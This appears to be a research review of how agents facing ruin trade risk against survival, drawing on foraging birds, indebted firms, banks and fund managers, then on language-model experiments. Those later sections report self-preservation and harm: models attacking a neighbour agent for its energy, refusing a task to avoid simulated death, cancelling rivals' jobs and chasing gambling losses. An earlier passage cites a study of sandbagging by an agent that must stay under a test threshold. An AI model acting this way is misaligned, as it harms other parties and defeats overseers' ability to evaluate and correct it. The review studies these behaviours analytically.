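An agent may plan over fewer rounds than its principal cares about, either because its designer chose a short horizon or because planning further ahead takes too much computation. This mismatch causes conflict even if the principal's losses have the same cap as the agent's.

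Suppose an agent starts with a budget of 1 and always plans only one round ahead. It flips the risky coin first, because that gives an expected budget of 5.5, while the safe coin gives 2. If it wins, it has 11 and takes the safe coin from then on. Over ten rounds, it ends with either 20 or nothing, an average of 10, while taking the safe coin every time would have given 11. Over 100 rounds, it averages 55, while the safe coin would have given 101. The agent's only bad choice is in the first round, but the shortfall grows with the number of rounds the principal cares about, because losing that flip forfeits every later round.

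An agent that looks further ahead than its principal makes the opposite mistake. For a person with one question left to ask and a budget of 20, the best answer is the moderate one, worth 7. An assistant that expects 500 more rounds would give the vague answer, worth 1, to protect a future that the person does not care about.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how many rounds to add to a short horizon before the agent prefers a safer action. An additional round is worth something only if the agent survives to play it, so it should add more value to the safer action. The risky action starts with a lead, and each additional round reduces it by roughly the survival gap times the value of a round. The number of additional rounds, ΔT, is therefore approximately proportional to the value at stake divided by the survival gap:

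$$\Delta T \;\propto\; \frac{v_1(b)}{\beta}.$$

Here $v_1(b)$ is the reward the agent expects over its short horizon, and β is the survival gap between the safer and riskier actions at the lowest budgets. The agent has to look much further ahead when this reward is large or the survival gap is small.

The formula gives a proportion rather than a number of rounds. Dividing it by the value of one later round (1 for the coins and about 7 for the assistant) makes it comparable with the earlier calculations. The short horizon is one round in each case.

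| Case | Estimated additional rounds | Additional rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, budget 1 | 4.5 ÷ (0.5 × 1) = 9 | 8 |
| Assistant, budget 20 | 8.5 ÷ (0.05 × 7) ≈ 24 | About 22 |
| Assistant, budget 1 | 9.45 ÷ (0.05 × 7) = 27 | About 185 |

The estimate works well in the first two cases and badly in the third. It uses the survival gap for a single round, but an assistant with a budget of 1 has to give 20 vague answers to reach safety, and it earns little in the meantime. If the vague answer also fails 1% of the time, as in the earlier variation, the estimate rises to about 34 rounds, although the earlier calculation showed that no horizon is long enough.

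The derivation also has a gap, because it gives only a minimum for how much each action gains from an additional round, which isn't enough to determine which action gains more. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe their result as approximate, and it is best read as a rule about what makes the necessary horizon longer or shorter.

### When the principal can replace the agent

Ruin ends everything for the agent but may be only a minor setback for the principal. A company whose assistant drives away one user can serve the next, and the owner of a trading program can restart it with new money. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not model replacement, but their model implies that a principal who can recover in this way will often find the agent too cautious.

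Suppose the principal can replace a ruined assistant immediately at a cost of k, and the later rounds then continue much as they would have done. Ruin costs the agent its whole future but costs the principal only k, on top of the loss that caused it. At a budget of 20 or less, leaving out the later rounds, the three answers are worth the following to the principal:

- vague: 1
- moderate: 7 − 0.1k
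- extreme: 4.5 − 0.05k

If replacing the agent costs k, the moderate answer is best for the principal when k is below 50, the extreme answer when k is between 50 and 70, and the vague answer when k is above 70. These are the same thresholds as in the calculation without replacement, with k in place of the value of the later rounds. If k is 10, the moderate answer is worth 6 to the principal after subtracting the expected cost of replacement. An agent that expects 500 more rounds still gives the vague answer, which is worth 5 less to the principal.

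Replacement makes no such difference with the coins, because the safe coin also has the higher average reward. An agent that avoids ruin and a principal who counts losses in full would both choose it.

Running many copies of an agent resembles replacement only if the other copies can take over a ruined copy's work. If 1,000 assistants each serve a different user and each has a 5% chance of losing that user, the principal loses 5% of the future rewards on average, the same share as with one assistant. Many copies make the total more predictable, which matters to a risk-averse principal but not to a risk-neutral one. If another copy can easily step in, the principal loses much less from each ruin and should want the agents to take more risks.

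Jensen and Meckling argue that human managers depart less from the owners' interests when they are easy to evaluate and cheap to replace, because other managers compete for their jobs. For a survival-constrained agent, cheap replacement can instead widen the conflict, because it changes what the principal wants but not how the agent values its own survival.

A principal can also create a survival constraint by testing an agent and withdrawing it if it does too well on something dangerous. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent has reason to underperform when its survival depends on staying under a test threshold.

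### A conflict without private interests

In economics, moral hazard is the problem of motivating an agent whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. In Holmström's basic version, the agent receives pay s, chooses effort e and has utility u(s) − c(e), where c(e) measures how much the agent dislikes the effort. The principal keeps the output minus the pay. The principal has to tie pay to results to make the effort worthwhile for the agent, but results depend partly on luck, so this puts risk on an agent who dislikes it. The survival-constrained agent dislikes neither effort nor risk, and it receives no separate pay.

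Recent economic work on AI usually gives the agent some interest of its own. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values the firm's expected profit but also a "proxy score" that the owner does not value, such as credit for passing a test without solving the intended problem. The agent moves capacity away from useful work until moving one more unit would lower expected profit by as much as it raised the score.

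Competition can limit how much capacity Pinter's agents divert. When they divert more, firms want less labour and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin and further diversion less attractive. But diversion also raises the chance of an economy-wide loss, which reduces profits but not the proxy score. Without the score, the agent would divert nothing. The survival-constrained agent has no competing interest of this kind for competition to restrain.

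*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's theory to artificial agents by identifying two gaps. The first is a specification gap, because the principal cannot write down everything that matters. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The second is an information gap, because the agent may act on sources the principal never sees. Neither gap exists in the assistant's last round, since its reward table is complete and both sides know the odds. The principal still loses 2.5, which Jensen and Meckling would count as residual loss, the value lost when an agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for the principal.

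Information still matters, because a principal who could watch and overrule every answer would order the moderate one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the principal has only a limited ability to observe or interpret the agent's actions. Without this limit the conflict would be trivial to fix, but the limit does not cause it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives unequal information a larger role, arguing that even a principal who could inspect an AI system's internal states might fail to infer its intentions. In the survival model, the principal could know the agent's intentions perfectly and still dislike its choice.

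The standard economic solution for a risk-neutral agent is to sell it the project. The agent pays a fixed sum and keeps all the returns, so it has every reason to choose well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) states that this works only if the agent is not "wealth-constrained". The survival constraint breaks this condition. An assistant that owned the whole project but had only 10 would still lose only 10 when an answer cost 100.

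Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast human agents, who come with their own utility functions, with AI agents, which in principle share their designer's goal because the designer sets it. In their account, conflict begins when the stated reward differs from what people value. The survival model adds a case in which the reward is right but the agent and its principal still prefer different actions.

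*Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?* (2010) finds that limited liability leads risk-neutral individuals acting for themselves to take more risk, but does not necessarily have this effect on managers under contract who must first put effort into gathering information. Their employer does best by raising the reward for outcomes that good work makes relatively more likely, and the managers may then make less risky decisions. The survival-constrained agent is more like the individuals than the managers, since nobody has adjusted its rewards to account for the cap on its losses.

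The conflict comes from planning correctly around the stopping rule, so a cruder agent can sometimes serve the principal better. An assistant that ignored the rule and always chose the highest average reward would give the moderate answer in the last round, as the principal wants. Marklund and colleagues reach a related result for agents with faulty rewards, where simple or random behaviour is safe and competent behaviour leads to catastrophe. With a budget of 20 and more than seven rounds to come, however, the cruder assistant would still give the moderate answer when the principal would want a safer one.

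## Do animals, firms and banks close to ruin behave this way?

Biologists and economists have recorded how animals, firms and banks behave as their resources run low. Capped losses should push them towards gambling, and the value of surviving towards caution. Few studies measure a budget or a horizon precisely enough to test the model's thresholds, but many can show which of the two forces is stronger.

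### Hungry birds

A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to survive a night in which it cannot feed. In 1981, Stephens worked out how such a bird should choose between two food sources with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. The result is known as the energy-budget rule, and Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, give it in symbols. Suppose the bird has reserves $x_0$ and s hours left, and gains g an hour on average from either source. It should choose the variable source if

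$$x_0 + g s < x_s,$$

where $x_s$ is the reserve it needs for the night. If the left side is larger, it should choose the steady source.

A bird has time for one more visit and must choose between two dishes. One always holds four seeds, and the other holds one or seven with equal probability. If the bird needs five more seeds to survive, it will certainly starve if it chooses the steady dish, but has an even chance with the variable one. If it needs only three, the steady dish guarantees survival, while the variable dish still gives it only an even chance.

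Jarne Ornia and colleagues would call both choices survival-seeking, because each gives the bird its best chance of avoiding ruin. Like the gambler who uses bold play, the hungry bird fails if it falls at all short of its target. Falling four seeds short is no worse than falling one short, so its losses are capped. The bird has no principal, so foraging experiments test only the predicted attitudes to risk, not the conflict that may follow from them.

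Caraco and colleagues ran the first direct test in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds. The same birds avoided a dish with a variable number of seeds when they could expect to eat enough that day and chose it when they could not. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports 84 experiments on four birds of a related species. Each bird needed 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady, 602 of them after nine in the morning. Caraco took the food away at nine and began feeding the bird again one, two or four hours later, at a rate that would leave it with more than enough, nearly enough or far too little by the end of the day. The bird then chose 25 times between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Choosing one dish at least 18 times counted as a preference.

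| Energy budget | Seeds expected (602 needed) | Preferred the fixed dish | No clear preference | Preferred the variable dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Roughly balanced | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The pattern fits the rule closely, but the experiments' design makes it hard to interpret. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) points out that in the early junco experiments, the wait after each choice was proportional to the number of seeds the bird had just eaten. Its hourly intake was therefore the same whichever dish it chose, so choosing the variable dish could not have saved it from starving. The waits also varied more at the variable dish, and animals of many species prefer variable delays whether or not they are short of food. Caraco's feeding rates made the wait per seed twice as long on the negative budget as on the positive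 one. A preference for variable delays could therefore explain part of the switch.

In a later experiment (1990), Caraco and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. A bird needs more energy in the cold, so food that is plenty on a warm day can be too little on a cold one. Yellow-eyed juncos could choose either four seeds or an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the four seeds at 19°C and tended to prefer the gamble at 1°C.

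The evidence from other species is weaker. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies, 19 of which changed the animals' energy budgets and varied the amount of food. The animals shifted at least partly in the predicted direction in 14 of these 19, but they switched completely from avoiding variability to seeking it in only eight. Kacelnik and Bateson suspect that the true success rate is lower, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 count by Kacelnik and El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch.

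The order of animals' choices is also a problem for the rule. If a bird below the threshold gambles and loses, it falls even further below, so it should gamble again. But rats, monkeys and people often stay with the variable option after a good outcome and leave it after a bad one.

Some of the failures may come from applying a one-day rule to animals that have to survive a whole winter. Houston and Rosenström explain that when many days remain, a bird does better to avoid starting the next day with very low reserves. Each extra unit of energy is then worth less than the one before, which favours the steady source. Because of this survival term, low reserves alone do not make gambling the best choice. The theory also becomes harder to refute, because a hungry bird that chooses the steady source may be planning for the next week or may not be following the theory at all. Caraco suggested that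 a bird in a poor environment may survive better by using less energy than by gambling for more.

A rival explanation relies on Weber's law instead of the risk of starvation. Under this law, an animal's error in judging a quantity grows in proportion to the quantity. Kacelnik and Bateson argue that this is the only general explanation for why animals tend to avoid variable amounts of food and seek variable delays in getting it, although it does not explain why the energy budget should matter. Houston and Rosenström find some derivations of this kind unconvincing and conclude that the field has no simple general account. The junco experiments therefore show that animals can switch to gambling when short of food, but not that they usually do.

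### Indebted firms

Firms fit the model more closely, because the owners of a limited company can lose no more than they invested, and its lenders bear any further loss. Jensen and Meckling predicted that the owners of a heavily indebted firm would move it into riskier projects, which economists call risk-shifting. If the cap on owners' losses were the only influence, firms should take more risk as they approach bankruptcy.

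Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, looked for this behaviour in 40 years of data. Firms usually invest less when the future is uncertain, because waiting can help them avoid a mistake. Eisdorfer found that higher volatility led distressed firms to invest more, and that their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. Both findings are consistent with owners gambling with their lenders' money. The evidence is indirect, because Eisdorfer used the timing and results of investments and did not measure how risky each project was at the start.

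Oil and gas companies offer a more direct measure. They drill exploratory wells to find new reserves and development wells to tap reserves they have already found. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected the accounts of 184 such companies, which have to report spending on the two types separately. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of their development wells, so a company that wanted to gamble could do so by exploring more.

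The companies explored less. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, the share of its investment that went into high-risk projects fell by 8.5% of the average share. In the quarter of observations with the heaviest debts, the share was lower by 21.6% of the average. If the average share were 20%, for example, the two figures would be about 18.3% and 15.7%. Companies also cut back on risk in the years before they declared bankruptcy.

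Debt and risk could move together for other reasons, so Gilje also used the collapses in commodity prices in 1998 and 2008, which sharply increased some companies' debt burdens. These companies reduced their risk relative to similar companies that the price falls had affected less. The result is strong evidence against a general tendency to gamble, but it does not prove that the owners wanted to survive. Development wells usually bring in money sooner than exploratory ones, so a company short of cash may prefer them for that reason alone.

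Lenders may have forced some of the caution. Companies with bank loans, debts due soon, and many or strict financial covenants reduced risk the most. A covenant is a loan condition, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. None of the banks in the sample had restricted exploration directly, but breaking a covenant gives the lender power over the firm, so a company close to breaking one has good reason to avoid a large loss.

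*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) found that lenders played a similar role in firms hit by hurricanes. Moderately distressed firms responded by moving into high-risk, low-value lines of business. The most distressed firms did not, because they had broken covenants and their lenders had gained control. An earlier version of the study (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) reports that the moderately distressed firms then failed at unusually high rates.

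In the last round of the coin problem, the agent gambles at the lowest budgets and plays safe at higher ones. The hurricane study found nearly the opposite among distressed firms, because those closest to ruin were no longer free to choose. As in Zhang and colleagues' model, the cap on losses encourages gambling only if a single loss can overshoot the point where the game stops. That is less likely when a lender steps in while the owners still have something to lose.

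Company pension funds provide another test. A US company that promises its workers a fixed pension has to set money aside for it, and a federal insurer covers much of the shortfall if the company fails. A weak company with an underfunded pension plan could therefore put the money into shares and leave the insurer with the losses. *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (Rauh, 2009) found that companies with poorly funded plans and weak credit ratings held more of their pension money in cash and government debt, while those with well-funded plans and strong ratings held more in shares. Individual companies also moved towards safer assets as their finances worsened, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from permanent differences between cautious and adventurous companies.

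*Risk shifting in pension investment* disputes how far this result extends. It argues that gambling is worthwhile only when a company is in distress and its pension fund is also severely short of money, because otherwise too little of the loss would fall on the insurer. It finds that companies in this position invested in ways consistent with risk-shifting. The argument agrees with the model, in which the cap has no effect until a loss can exceed the budget. An average across all weak companies could therefore hide gambling by the few for which the cap matters.

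### Banks and the value of a charter

A nearly insolvent bank can try to recover by making risky loans, which economists call gambling for resurrection. The owners keep the bank if the loans pay off, while the deposit insurer bears much of the loss if the loans fail. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money when the bank takes more risk, so it can keep borrowing when an ordinary firm could not. The argument shaped US banking law after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many failing lenders appeared to offer high interest rates to attract deposits for risky investments.

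Charter value, the worth of the future business that a bank can do only while it keeps its licence, counteracts a bank's incentive to take risks. It plays the same part as the survival term in the agent's value equation. Keeley argued in 1990 that banks take more risk when their charters are worth less, and later work has supported this link.

In the earlier example, an even bet of 30 was worth 10 to an agent with a budget of 10 and one round left. If a bank with the same funds also has a charter worth W, which it loses when it fails, the bet is worth 10 − 0.5W, so the bank should gamble only if W is below 20. Distressed banks should be the most likely to gamble, because they are more likely to have little of their own money to lose and poor prospects, which make W low.

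*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) tests this on 15,915 US commercial banks from 1985–1994, which includes the savings and loan crisis, and 8,131 from 2005–2014, which includes the global financial crisis.

They counted a bank as distressed in any quarter when it was in the lowest tenth on two measures at once. One was equity, meaning the bank's own funds, as a share of its assets. The other was the Z-score:

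$$Z = \frac{\text{average return on assets} + \text{equity as a share of assets}}{\text{standard deviation of return on assets}}.$$

A bank's Z-score is the size of the loss that would wipe out its equity, measured in standard deviations of its profits. A bank with equity of 6% of assets, an average return on assets of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a Z-score of 12. Only 3% to 4% of bank-quarters met both conditions. These banks were about 18 to 23 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years, when the average chance was about 2%, so the measure does identify banks close to ruin.

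Distressed banks were losing about 7% of their equity each quarter. If they had done nothing, their debts would have grown relative to their equity. The table shows what happened over the following year compared with other banks, outside the crisis years. The estimates are from slides for an earlier version of the study, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*

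| Change relative to other banks | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | +0.87 points | +0.82 points |
| Total assets | −8.2% | −7.7% |
| Loans | −8.7% | −7.8% |
| Deposits | −9.2% | −9.3% |
| Employees | −7.0% | −5.6% |

The rise in equity is large for banks whose equity averaged only 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. They also issued shares and cut dividends by about a quarter. A bank that wanted to gamble would have done better to pay dividends while it could, because creditors could not then reach that money.

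Distressed banks' deposit rates also fell relative to those of other banks. The slides give a reduction of about 2.6%, which would turn a rate of 5% into about 4.87%. The 2020 paper gives 0.026%, which appears to be a change in a logarithm mislabelled as a percentage. On either figure, the typical distressed bank was not bidding for deposits to fund a last gamble.

The global financial crisis weakened the pattern. Distressed banks that received no capital from the government's rescue programme raised their equity ratio by only about 0.3 percentage points during the worst years, mainly because they did not issue new shares. They still cut their loans and deposits, and by more than distressed banks did in calmer years.

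Measured risk at distressed banks also fell. Their average Z-score more than doubled over the following year, their earnings became steadier, and in the second period they moved into assets that regulators consider safer. The rise in Z-scores is weaker evidence than the fall in assets and deposits, because each score uses four quarters of profits. A bank that became distressed after one terrible quarter would therefore have a better score a year later even if it had changed nothing. Ben-David and colleagues checked whether the fall in assets and deposits was a natural return to normal by comparing the figures with each bank's own five-year average, and found an even larger reduction.

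Banks that fail within the year drop out of the sample, and those may be the ones that gambled. Ben-David and colleagues found similar results when they shortened the period to one quarter, so that fewer banks dropped out. Banks that later failed also cut their assets, deposits and staff, although losses still raised their ratio of debt to equity. But in the first period they paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived, as expected if they were gambling for resurrection.

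The sample also includes only commercial banks, while the savings and loan crisis fell hardest on savings and loan associations, a different kind of lender. The study therefore shows that gambling was not typical of commercial banks at the time, but it cannot rule out gambling by the savings and loan associations that made the idea famous. It also cites work that reaches the opposite conclusion, including a study in which Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that US banks tended to take more risk after their share prices slumped.

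Regulation explains some of the caution, but probably not all. After a 1991 law required US regulators to step in early when a bank's capital ran low, distressed banks rebuilt their equity over 50% faster than before, although the improvement did not carry over to the second period. Distressed banks had also been cutting their debts before the law, and the second-period results held when Ben-David and colleagues excluded the banks that the law restricted. In their 2019 working paper, they attributed the similarity between the periods to economic forces beyond formal regulation. The paper's online entry, revised in December 2025, gives the same conclusion.

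According to the study, these forces may include charter value (the value of a bank's future business), depositors and business partners who may leave a weak bank, and managers' fears for their jobs and reputations. The study measures only the combined result, so it cannot show how much of the caution comes from charter value, or whether capped losses made the banks less cautious than they would otherwise have been.

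The caution of real firms and banks is weak evidence that the agent in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model would be cautious at the same distance from ruin. Like the human trader in the earlier comparison, a bank manager can lose a career as well as the money, while the agent has nothing further at stake. The agent also has no lender to take control when its budget runs low.

### Fund managers

A hedge fund manager often receives a share of the fund's profits but does not repay a share of its losses. Commonly, the manager earns this bonus only when the fund rises above its previous highest value, known as the high-water mark. Like the cap on the agent's losses, this arrangement seems to reward risk for its own sake.

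If the manager of a fund of 100 receives 20% of any new profit, a safe investment that earns 5% brings a bonus of 1. A bet that gains or loses 30 with equal probability brings a bonus of 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. A manager who will leave at the end of the year and cares only about the average bonus should take the bet.

A manager who plans to stay has more to lose. If a loss takes the fund from 100 to 70, it has to grow by about 43% before the manager earns another bonus. At 5% a year, that takes more than seven years. The manager can still trade, but the bad year has cut off future income much as ruin would.

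*High-Water Marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) shows that a long enough horizon can remove the appetite for risk that a one-sided bonus seems to create. In the paper's model, a risk-neutral manager whose contract has no fixed end date puts a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets, as an ordinary risk-averse investor would. The incentive to take extreme risks comes from combining the one-sided bonus with a fixed end date.

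## Do language models behave this way?

Researchers have used experiments to see whether language models act as if ruin mattered. The model's budget in these experiments exists only in the text of a prompt, so the model, unlike a fund manager, has nothing to lose outside the conversation.

In some tests, the language model has a stock of money or energy that can run out, as in the survival model. The rules determine what the language model loses if it runs out, so researchers can often work out the best choice and compare it with the one the language model makes. In other tests, the experimenters threaten to dismiss or shut down a language model that performs badly. They do not specify what reward it would lose, so if it tries to avoid dismissal, the stopping rule alone cannot explain why.

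### The coin problem as a prompt

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the two-coin problem to five models released in 2024 and 2025. Three (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer directly. Each model had a budget of $1 and had to name its first coin in a game of three or ten rounds. The prompt described the model as a rational player who wants to maximise expected returns. One version of the prompt allowed as much computing as the model needed, and another asked for a fast, intuitive answer.

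| | 3 rounds, time to think | 3 rounds, fast answer | 10 rounds, time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first coin if debts don't count | Risky | Risky | Safe |
| Three reasoning models | Risky | Safe | Safe |
| Two other models | Safe | Not tested | Safe |

The models took the risky coin only when they could work the problem out, which fits the idea that the gamble comes from planning well. In the short game, o3 gave the correct values for the two possible first choices, 6.88 and 6.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out the whole backward induction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose the risky coin but showed no calculation beyond the first flip.

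The ten-round answers are less impressive. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a player who lost the flip as ending with zero. In the ten-round game, it subtracted the full $10, even from a player who had only $1. If losses count in full, the safe coin is best for any number of rounds, including three, where it is favoured by 3 to 1. So Gemini reached the safe answer because it changed how it counted losses, not because the game was longer. The other two reasoning models gave a few lines each, with no calculation that depended on the number of rounds.

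The wording of the prompt may have caused some of this. A player who loses the risky flip must "pay up" $10, and the game stops when the money runs out. The prompt does not specify whether a player with $1 still owes the other $9. If the player does, the safe coin is correct and the two models that answered directly made no mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash did describe the losing player as having a net worth of −$9.

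The prompt also has no principal, so the test cannot show a conflict of interest. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as a qualitative check and leave a proper experiment to others. A more precise version would specify who pays the debt and vary the number of rounds, so that researchers could compare each answer with the exact solution.

### Losing bets

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, ran a much larger set of games in which capped losses give almost no reason to gamble. Six small or older models each started with $100 and played a slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each bet lost 10% of the stake on average. A player can normally lose only what it has, so no one else bears any excess loss. An agent maximising its expected final balance would not bet at all, and neither would one trying to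 survive.

Every bet was $10 in half of the 19,200 games, while in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, 0% to 3% of the fixed-bet games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5% to 72% of the games where the model chose the amount. Part of this difference is mechanical, since a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go broke. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on three of the models, between games where the model always had to bet the maximum and games where it could bet any amount up to it. The models still went bankrupt more often when they had the choice, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

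Another experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B helps explain this odd result. When the rules set a stake of $70 for every round, the model usually stopped at its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it had to choose one stake at the start and keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%. When it could choose its stake each round, it played for about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85%. The damage came from the decisions it made after a loss. A single loss led the six models to raise the share of their remaining money that they staked by an average of 58%.

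The survival model predicts no gambling here at any budget or horizon. Some of the prompts left out the odds, which makes some of the bets excusable, but the comparison with equal maximum stakes included information about the odds. A language model that takes large risks as its money runs out may therefore be chasing its losses rather than exploiting a cap on them.

In a second game, the models could leave or pick one of three gambles that lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. It also made the models more likely to choose the most variable gamble, which lost no more on average than the least variable one. A player who must reach a target has good reason to choose the more variable gamble, as in bold play. But the models raised their targets during nearly half of the games, which makes no sense for a player who only wants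 to reach the target.

In the slot-machine games, telling a model to maximise its final balance didn't reduce the extra bankruptcies that came with letting it choose its stake, but explicitly telling it to maximise expected value reduced them in every model that had shown the problem.

### Simulated businesses

Business simulations are closer to the work that companies might give an agent, and some test recent models. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 Sol each run an online business for a year. Revenue stays in escrow for nine days and then takes more time to reach the bank, so no cash comes in before day 15. The business fails if its bank balance is below zero on ten mornings in a row, which happened in 10 of the 90 runs.

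Two runs with GPT-5.5 failed on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. The account must have been overdrawn since about day 8, which looks more like a failure to allow for slow payments than a gamble. Across all the runs, accounts were overdrawn for 177 days in total. On 66 of those days, the missing money was already in the revenue wallet, but the agent had not moved it to the bank in time.

The agents also had no tool that counted their overdrawn mornings, whereas the agent in the survival model always knows how far it is from ruin. One run with Claude Opus 4.6 survived fifteen overdrafts because they were scattered through the year.

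The trade-off between survival and growth appears in the results. Businesses with large cash reserves were more likely to survive but grew less. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most and had the largest fall in assets, measured in yuan, although a richer business has more to lose. Five models had falls of more than half their peak assets, including all four that ever went bankrupt.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated startup for 500 days. Most leading models in mid-2026 struggled to finish without going bankrupt. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and future cash under different scenarios, which is the kind of planning the survival model assumes.

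Bankruptcy rates alone can't show whether an agent took a deliberate risk or made a mistake. To find out, an experimenter would have to put the agent in the same financial position with different amounts of time left and see whether its choices changed.

### When thinking uses up the budget

Planning costs nothing in the survival model. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made it the main expense. Five small language models share a simulated economy for 30 days. Each day, an agent can attempt a job, give energy to another agent or do nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice questions that earn 200, 500 or 800 units of energy if the answer is right. The energy cost of writing T tokens is

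$$C = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S},$$

where S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore costs 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for a model of size 9. An agent with no energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

The prompt gave every agent survival as its main motivation. It also gave each agent the goal of maximising its own energy in the competitive version, or the group's total energy in the cooperative version. The figures are averages over five runs.

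| Model | Size | Days active, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30 | 23.8 | 1.39 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30 | 28.8 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 |

The two larger models shut down in every run. When Hansen and colleagues deducted the same amount of energy per token for all the models, every agent survived to the end, although the larger ones still used the most energy.

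The larger models did little to save themselves. Doing nothing uses 10 units of energy plus the tokens an agent needs to make that decision, which is usually much less than working on a job uses. Qwen3.5-9B earned back only 38% of the energy it used in the competitive version, yet it attempted a job on 86% of its turns. An agent that put survival first would have worked less or thought more briefly.

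No model donated energy in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, Gemma4-E4B donated on 29% of its turns, and the two larger models received 59 donations over the five runs. Donating put the smaller models' own survival at risk, and some of them then shut down, which they had never done when competing. They had been told to maximise the group's energy, but the larger models regained less than half of the energy they used, so reviving them probably reduced the total.

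In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for one of the day's jobs. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in five competitive runs and never in the cooperative ones. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up the agent's turn. With 12 jobs a day and only five agents, it might also have cancelled a job nobody wanted.

Competing agents did try easier ways of getting ahead. They more often recommended the same job to several rivals, who would have had to split the reward, and they sometimes asked rivals for donations. Hansen and colleagues warn that their results, which come from small models and five runs per setting, can only suggest what might happen more generally.

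### Scarcity and harm to others

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents a more direct way to harm each other. The agents moved around a grid, collected food and died when they ran out of energy. The prompt gave them no goal but listed killing a neighbour and taking its energy among the possible actions. In the harshest test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side on a grid with no food.

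GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. All rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only six trials per model.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. The result fits at least as well with a model matching its behaviour to the kind of story the prompt suggests. If there were six trials of each version, a difference as large as five attacks in one and one in the other would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

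In a second test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north of the grid within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When poison blocked the way and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, four models complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami describe the refusals as putting survival before the task. But an agent that cared only about the treasure could also have had reason to turn back, because it couldn't collect the treasure if it died on the way. The three models that always complied advanced 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 when the path was safe, so the poison may have stopped them partway.

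*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents can harm people by taking electricity. Four copies of one model have to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which the prompt describes as supplying hospitals and homes. In one of the three settings, power is scarce, and the battery holds just enough for all four agents to survive if they share it equally. In the other two, each agent starts with enough power to survive without taking more.

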